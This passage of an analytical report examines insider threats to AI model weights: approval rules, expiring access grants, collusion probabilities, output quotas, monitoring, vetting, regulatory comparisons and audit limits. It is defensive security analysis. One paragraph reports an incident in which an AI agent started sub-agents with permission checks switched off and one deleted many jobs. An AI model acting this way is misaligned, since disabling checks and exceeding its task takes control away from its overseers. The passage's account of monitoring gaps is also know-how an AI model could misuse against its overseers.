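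Anthropic replaced that version of the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In its roadmap, Anthropic now promises protections at least as rigorous as the present ones, but it adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The new promise is more realistic than the old one, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

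### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's public documents explain how a person gets access but leave out most of the figures that would show how well the rule works.

| Question | Anthropic's public answer |
|---|---|
| What does an employee need to get access? | A physical key, a reason and a second person's authorization |
| How long does a grant last? | A limited period, length not stated |
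| How many people can request one? | Not stated |
| How many exceptions are there? | Some in May 2025, number not stated |
| Do cloud partners have the same protections? | They must have equivalent controls, but the details are confidential |

Anthropic has passed several outside audits, including SOC 2, and reports that earlier reviewers suggested important improvements to the design of its controls. The auditors may have seen some of the missing figures, but the certificates don't include them. The roadmap is also redacted, although all full-time employees and the board can read the full version.

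Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a list of approvers to choose which accounts to steal. Totals would reveal much less. A developer could publish how many people are eligible for raw access to its most capable model, how many grants it issued in the past three months and how many exceptions remain. If the number of grants fell while the amount of research stayed the same, outsiders would have some evidence that restricted interfaces were replacing raw access. An auditor would still have to confirm that researchers hadn't moved to longer grants or found a way around the system.

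## Authorized insiders and colluding approvers

Even if a developer properly approves every grant in a quarter, somebody could still use one of them to steal a model. If the engineer from the first example is dishonest, she can wait for a real fault, repair the server in forty minutes and spend the rest of her two hours copying the weights. A more careful approver would also have approved her request, because nothing was wrong with it.

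An insider needs a dishonest colleague only for access that no real task would justify, such as copying the whole model to a new site. If she works alone, the main protection is a limit on what an ordinary grant lets her do. For unusual requests, it matters who approves them and whether she can influence the choice of approver.

### Anthropic's exclusion of people who can request access

Anthropic acknowledged this limit in the security standard it activated in May 2025. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not the "sophisticated" insiders at the centre of Habryka's dispute with the company. Everyone eligible for a grant counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill or motive. Anthropic's approval rule still applies to these people, but the company doesn't claim to be highly protected against them.

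Until that month, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company gave two main reasons for the broader exclusion. It was concerned about large numbers of people getting help with weapons from a model without safeguards, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much.

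The second reason is weaker because one employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards. Having few employees capable of theft makes it less likely but no less harmful. The first reason may also be weakening. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects theft to become comparatively more attractive as it closes other routes to using its models without safeguards.

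Anthropic's policy no longer lists excluded attackers, but its risk reports still exclude sophisticated insiders. In 2025, the company argued that protection against them was unnecessary. In February 2026, it gave a franker reason, that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it again excluded them, along with state attackers who use previously unknown flaws, and added that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard of security.

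Version 3.4 sets a much higher goal for the industry. Once AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic counts a company's chief executive among those insiders. However, Anthropic does not commit to meeting this goal regardless of what its competitors do.

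Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a security drive that began in April 2026 reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it does not give the number before or after. Some accounts therefore still had such access almost a year after Anthropic announced expiring permissions for weights. During the same drive, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. That should help more against an authorized insider than reducing standing access, because the insider would have to get a destination allowed before sending the weights there.

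### Cases in which the access was legitimate

Edward Snowden administered systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor, and in 2013 he gave journalists many classified documents. Prosecutors charged him with espionage offences that June, but he was already abroad and did not stand trial. He has acknowledged taking the documents.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress the same month that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he announced a plan to replace about 90 percent of them with automation. Replacing administrators goes further than the two-person rule, because an administrator whose job includes moving files can give a colleague a true reason for moving them. But the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access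 and had not fully introduced the technology to oversee them.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and did not include model weights. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he copied text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, starting in May 2022. Google found the uploads around the end of 2023.

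Time limits would probably have made little difference, because Ding's job gave him access to such files and he copied them over many months. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. The colleague may have thought this was a harmless favour.

Anthropic had a less serious case involving contractors in April 2026. A few people at companies that label data for it exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access to one of the company's most capable models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and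 contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or reached customers' data.

An authorized person can also cause harm unintentionally through an AI agent. In an incident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone, and would have had much less to notice if the agent had copied a file instead.

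DiMolfetta and Croxton reported an alleged bugging attempt at OpenAI. Approval rules for computer systems would not cover it, because a bug picks up conversations, and people don't request approval before they talk to each other.

### The chance of finding a willing approver

Suppose that 30 people can approve a request, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of being willing to help with a theft. If software assigns the approver at random, the request reaches a willing one 0.5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 30 is willing is much higher:

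1 − 0.995^30 = 14 percent

An insider who can choose the approver, and who knows whom to choose, is therefore about 28 times as likely to succeed.

Looking for a willing approver is risky for an insider, though. If one in ten honest colleagues would report an approach, an insider who asked people in a random order would find a willing approver before being reported only about 5 percent of the time. If half would report it, the figure falls to 1 percent. A company can therefore gain a lot by making approaches easy to report.

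These calculations assume that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's and of who is asking. That assumption is wrong when the approvers include friends of the insider. If an insider has three friends among the approvers, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is also 14 percent. Friends are less likely to report being asked, and a friend may approve without realizing that there is a theft, as Ding's colleague may have done with the badge.

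Shared managers weaken rules that require more than one approver. If each approver has a 0.5 percent chance of being willing to collude, the chance that two randomly chosen approvers are both willing is about one in 40,000. But if both report to the same manager, who has a 0.5 percent chance of being dishonest and can get them to approve anything, the risk rises to about one in 200, roughly the same as with a single approver.

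An attacker who uses coercion chooses the target, so the average rate of dishonesty hardly matters. RAND cites a newspaper report that Russia has forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. An approver threatened in this way might have passed every test of character. Keeping the list of approvers confidential makes them harder to target, although colleagues will usually know who is on it.

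Random assignment still helps if an attacker controls one of the 30 approvers, since a single request reaches that person only 3.3 percent of the time. But an insider can file many legitimate requests, and over 20 requests the chance that at least one reaches the controlled approver is 49 percent. If the software shows who will decide, the insider can wait for the controlled approver's name to appear and then widen the request. The software should lock the contents of a request before it assigns an approver, and hide the approver's name until the decision.

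### Limits on what a grant can remove

A limit on output works even if the reason given for access is true and the approver is honest. One example is RAND's monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher. A developer that enforces this quota has less reason to worry about how long each access grant lasts.

How well this works depends on how much a thief needs to take. A model that takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per weight takes up 250 GB at 4 bits per weight. RAND advises developers to plan for theft of the smaller version, because such models still perform reasonably well. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text, and RAND warns that perhaps a quarter of the weights could provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long the theft would take if everyone involved used their whole quota for it.

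| People involved | Whole compressed model (250 GB) | A quarter of it (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 months | 62.5 months |
| 5 | 50 months | 12.5 months |
| 50 | 5 months | 1.25 months |

One person would need almost 21 years to remove the whole compressed model, which is longer than most people stay in a job and longer than a model stays valuable. Five people would need more than four years, and any of them could lose their nerve or talk. Fifty people could finish in five months, but it is hard to imagine that many colluding. An attacker who took over 50 researchers' accounts could work just as fast without their consent.

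RAND gives 50 as an example of how many accounts might have a quota. It also suggests, as an example, limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty people with quotas of 1 GB a month could together remove 600 GB a year, 60 times that limit. A developer that adopted the personal quota but not the total limit would be much less protected than it thought.

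Dividing 10 GB equally among 50 people gives each about 17 MB a month. In the earlier example of interpretability research, that is enough to record a model's internal values for about eight tokens. A shared allowance would be more practical, because few people need to take out much data in the same month. The developer could require separate approval for anyone who needs an unusually large share.

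RAND's highest security level would still let up to 50 GB a month leave the isolated network, as much as 50 personal quotas combined. Unlike with personal quotas, several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. Reviewers would need to understand the files, since someone could hide weights in what looks like experimental results.

Quotas do little to protect secrets that take up little space. A thousand pages of plain text take up only a few megabytes, so on the first day of the month an insider could remove documents like those Ding took. Protecting such documents depends more on limiting how many people can open them.

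### Rotation and separate reporting lines

Changing approvers every few months breaks up pairs who have learned to trust each other, but it also gives more people a turn. If only eight people serve as approvers, the chance that at least one is willing to collude is 3.9 percent. If all 30 take turns over a year, the chance that a willing person serves at some point is back to 14 percent, although that person has less time to help. Rotation therefore makes most sense when a theft would take a long time.

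Compulsory leave has a similar limit. Banks use it because some frauds are discovered when the person hiding them is away. It would do nothing about an engineer who copied a whole model in one afternoon, but it might expose one who removes 1 GB every month, if a colleague covering the work finds transfers that no experiment explains.

Approvers who answer to different managers are harder for one manager to pressure. In any company, though, the management lines meet at the top, so staff also need a way to report a senior person. RAND recommends, at its fourth security level, that employees have clear instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report that the company is breaking its scaling policy. One of the choices must be an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge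 of the policy, and if the report concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can deter people who know about it and detect some of those who go ahead anyway. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights, to deter misuse. At higher levels, it also recommends some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, so that an insider can't plan around all of them.

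A system that checks each transfer separately will miss colluders who all stay within their quotas. For suspicious queries to a model, RAND recommends adding up activity across each user's sessions and across all users, and a developer could do the same for output. If five people who rarely used their full quotas all start doing so in the same week, the developer should investigate, whereas one researcher who does so every month may simply have a demanding project.

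RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to access, and raising an alarm if someone does. Many experts think such traps are ineffective. They would be especially weak against an authorized insider, who knows where the real weights are and has a legitimate reason to access them.

Colleagues sometimes notice what software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of removing data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. But the figure covers only employees who were caught, and those who attract attention are presumably more likely to be caught. Colleagues who notice something also may not report it.

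Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip and about the agent from missing jobs, not from its monitoring. At the time of the August risk report, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters, according to ai.rud.is. By the end of that month, Anthropic had extended it to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It had also expanded what it could observe on its own machines, which matters for detecting people who copy files without using an agent.

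### Vetting

RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At its fourth level, people with direct access would go through something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This would include some monitoring of the employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

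Screening works poorly when the problem is rare. Suppose 200 researchers have access and one of them is willing to steal. A test that catches 80 percent of such people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag about ten innocent researchers and have a 20 percent chance of missing the would-be thief. The company could hardly dismiss everyone it flagged. It could restrict their access while it investigated, but that would risk turning innocent people against it.

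Vetting may do more to deter people than to identify them. RAND considers it unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, but reports that at least some forms deter misconduct. It also reports that people seem to follow the rules better after signing a statement about the consequences of a breach. Such a statement might stop someone who is careless or tempted by money, but it would probably have little effect on an approver whose family is under threat.

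## What standards, regulators and governments require

Anthropic and OpenAI both require a second person's approval before an employee can access model weights, but no AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires that approval or requires the access to expire. The most specific binding rule on just-in-time elevation applies to the Microsoft accounts of US civilian agencies.

A binding rule has the force of law. A contractual standard applies because a customer or business partner requires it. A voluntary commitment depends on a company keeping its promise, and anyone can ignore advice. The same text can belong to more than one group. For example, some security controls that bind a US federal agency are only advice to an AI developer.

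### The controls in NIST's catalogue

Many other rules draw on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue usually called SP 800-53. Four of its entries bear most directly on privileged access:

- Automatic account removal, AC-2(2): software removes or disables temporary and emergency accounts after a set period.
- Least privilege, AC-6: users and programs get only the access they need for their assigned tasks.
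- Dual authorization, AC-3(2): two authorized people must approve certain commands or actions.
- Audited override, AC-3(10): people in certain roles can bypass access controls under certain conditions, and the system records it.

The organization sets most of the details, including the period, commands, roles and conditions. One AI developer could require dual authorization for every copy of its weights and another only for deleting backups, and both could say they had adopted AC-3(2).

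NIST distinguishes emergency accounts from accounts of last resort. Staff create an emergency account quickly during a crisis, perhaps without the usual authorization, and it should exist only briefly. An account of last resort, such as a local login for when the network is down, stays available and is exempt from automatic removal. The sealed accounts that Microsoft recommends are accounts of last resort. If an organization confuses the two types, its software could delete the account it needs in an outage.

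Audited override is the NIST catalogue's version of break-glass access. NIST gives a threat to human life as one situation that might justify it. The control produces a record, but the requirement to review that record comes from a separate control on log review, which lets the organization decide how often to do so.

### Which controls are binding

A control in the catalogue is binding only once a baseline or contract includes it. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Federal agencies must start from these baselines for all systems except national security systems, which have their own rules.

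The low, moderate and high baselines all omit dual authorization and audited override. They also omit the catalogue's separate entries on dual authorization for audit logs and for system changes, and its entry on how quickly a change in someone's rights must take effect. Least privilege and automatic account removal are in the moderate and high baselines, but not the low one.

Suppose a federal agency runs the engineer's broken server and rates it as high-impact. The agency must log her use of privileged functions and periodically review whether she still needs her privileges. It must also separate certain duties, for example by not letting the people who manage access also manage the audit logs. But she can hold administrator rights permanently if the agency decides her job requires them, and nobody has to approve her login at two in the morning. The rule on automatic removal doesn't apply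 to her account because it isn't temporary.

Agencies can make a baseline stricter or looser. The U.S. Department of Education added least privilege and separation of duties to its low baseline. NIST also accepts substitutes when a control is impractical, so a small organization might audit more often or screen staff more thoroughly instead of separating duties.

Contracts can require stricter controls. NIST SP 800-172 is a supplement for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. It includes a requirement for dual authorization of critical or sensitive operations, which The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* reproduces. However, the Defense Department left this requirement out of the highest level of CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, written as an addition to SP 800-53, includes dual authorization,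 but no developer has to adopt it.

### CISA's directive on federal cloud settings

CISA's *BOD 25-01*, a directive from December 2024, goes further than the baselines by requiring federal civilian agencies to apply mandatory security settings to their cloud services. It covers only services for which CISA has published a final set of secure settings, which at first meant Microsoft's office services. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had to apply the mandatory settings by 20 June 2025.

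CISA's directive prohibits agencies from making permanent active assignments to highly privileged roles in Entra, though administrators can be permanently eligible for them. Each agency must have between two and eight Global Administrators, including those who are only eligible. Activating that role requires approval and must trigger an alert. At Stryker, a private company the directive didn't cover, the intruder reportedly created a new Global Administrator. CISA also requires an alert for that, although an intruder who already has the role might be able to turn the alert off.

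The settings still leave several gaps:

- The approval rule covers only the Global Administrator role. An agency can let people activate other powerful roles without anyone's consent.
- To check for permanent assignments, an agency looks for the word "Permanent" in a column of end times. An active assignment that lasts a year would apparently pass.
- Emergency accounts may keep their roles permanently. Because nobody has to activate such a role, using it wouldn't trigger the activation alert.
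- Service accounts may also keep permanent roles.

The Defense Department requires Entra to use Privileged Identity Management, according to STIGViewer, a site that reproduces the department's configuration requirements. Microsoft recommends in its guidance for the department using this software to convert permanent assignments to eligible ones.

CISA also publishes the advisory Zero Trust Maturity Model, which describes four stages of agency security. At the lowest stage, access is permanent and the agency reviews it periodically. At the next, access expires. At the highest, software automatically authorizes just-in-time access for individual actions and resources. The model favours short, narrow grants of access but does not require a second person to approve them.

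### Payment cards and ISO 27001

Contracts with banks and card companies require businesses that handle payment cards to follow the industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Under the standard, a business may enable a supplier's remote access account only while the supplier needs it. It may use a shared account only with management's approval and only while exceptional circumstances last. Access under these rules resembles a temporary grant, but the business decides what counts as exceptional.

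The standard is looser for employees' own accounts. Someone must approve an employee's privileges, and the business must review them at least every six months. An administrator can therefore keep the same rights for years if each review confirms them, and managers tend to confirm almost everything.

ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, leaves even more to judgment. An organization must restrict and manage privileged access rights, or explain why that control does not apply. A companion guide, ISO 27002, suggests granting privileged access only for as long as a task requires, but an organization can be certified without following the guide. A customer therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether administrators have standing privilege.

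### Rules for AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its security measures for unreleased weights include encryption, background checks and multifactor authentication. Developers should authorize only the people and software that need access, and check these authorizations at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

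The Code mentions neither expiring grants nor multi-party approval. A researcher who changes jobs the day after a check could keep access to the weights for almost six months. Developers must also list the attackers they aim to stop, including insiders, but the Code doesn't specify whether insiders include people entitled to request access. Anthropic signed the Code, yet its risk reports exclude those people from its security claims.

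California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't mention time-limited access or multi-party approval, but developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

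A developer that publishes a rule requiring two people to approve each grant therefore takes on a duty that the state can enforce, while one that promises only "appropriate access controls" takes on much less. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. They may also redact details to protect their security.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law on published frameworks, and it doesn't mention time limits on access or multi-party approval either. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under California's law, a theft of weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. The EU Code is much stricter and requires developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

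The US federal government has relied on AI companies' promises. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with these companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

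The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the White House has since published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these five commitments mentions time limits on access or multi-party approval. A company could include both in its minimum standards, but it could meet every deadline without them.

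### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Force | Must access expire? | Must a second person approve? | Must someone review emergency use? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's moderate and high baselines | Binding on US federal systems | Only temporary and emergency accounts | To create an account, not for each use | Only through general log reviews | Independent assessors |
| CISA's directive | Binding on US civilian agencies | Yes for the highest Microsoft roles, with exceptions | Only to activate the top role | No specific rule | Agencies, which report to CISA |
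| SB 53 | Binding on large AI developers | No | No | No | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | No | No | New York state officials |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | No | No | No | The EU's AI Office and outside reviewers |
| PCI DSS | Contract | Suppliers' remote access and exceptional use of shared accounts | For an employee's privileges, not for each use | Only through general log reviews | An outside assessor or the business itself |
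| ISO 27001 | Contract or choice | The organization decides | The organization decides | The organization decides | An outside certification body |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not in the dated commitments | Not in the dated commitments | Not in the dated commitments | An auditor the company hires |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model | Advice | Yes, above the lowest stage | No | No | Agencies themselves |

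The strictest access rules apply to office software, where an agency can usually reverse any damage. The rules for AI developers are the least specific about access, even though nobody can recover stolen model weights. This is partly deliberate, because lawmakers didn't want to put technical details into law that might soon be out of date. A law could avoid that problem by requiring some time limit on access and some form of second approval, and letting each developer choose the details.

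### What an audit can establish

An auditor can most easily establish that a process exists, by reading the policy, checking the software's settings and watching someone request a grant. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers roughly this much, because it examines the design of a company's controls on a single date. Organizations can also use automated tools to check settings continuously, as federal agencies do under CISA's directive. But neither method shows whether approvers read the requests.

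The auditor can examine a sample of past grants to find out whether people follow the process. For each grant, the auditor checks that someone other than the requester approved it, that the reason matches a real ticket and that access ended on time. A Type 2 SOC 2 report includes such tests over a period of months.

Auditors can find common carelessness by sampling grants, but they are likely to miss a rare crime. The forty engineers in the earlier example open 4,160 grants a year. If 1 percent of these are improper, a random sample of 25 has only a 22 percent chance of including one. The auditor would need to sample about 300 for a 95 percent chance. If only one grant that year was part of a theft, a sample of 300 would have a 93 percent chance of missing it.

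A sample of grants can't include access that bypassed the process, so the auditor should also compare the servers' login records with the grants. To catch an engineer who misused a properly approved grant, the auditor would have to examine what she did during the session.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the controls would resist an attack. A company could give a testing team one engineer's laptop and login, and ask it to obtain a decoy file stored under the same protection as the weights. In a second test, the company could make a tester eligible for access grants, to imitate a dishonest employee. Obtaining the file would prove that a weakness exists, but failing to obtain it would show only that this team did not find a way in during the time it had.

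Federal rules require little testing of this kind. NIST includes penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, only in its high baseline. None of its baselines include exercises that imitate a real attacker's whole campaign. NIST also notes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, although one control's failure may not matter to the system as a whole. Controls that each pass may also fail to protect the system. For example, a thief who controls two employees' accounts could satisfy both an approval rule and a login rule.

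Outside testers also need enough time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often give outside evaluators limited access and information, and days rather than weeks to do their work. Two organizations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These evaluators were testing models for dangerous abilities rather than auditing security, but a security auditor with a week would have similar trouble. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for model evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

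Giving auditors more access adds risk, because a thief could target the account of an auditor who can inspect everything. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where companies give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically and allow only the access their work requires. An auditor checking the controls on model weights could work under the same rules as the engineers, and could usually test those controls on a decoy, without access to the real weights.

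The Accord's auditors will probably start by checking whether a process exists. Companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and according to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company introduced the standards on the day they were due, an auditor who wanted to examine three months of access grants under them would have to wait until the end of April 2027.
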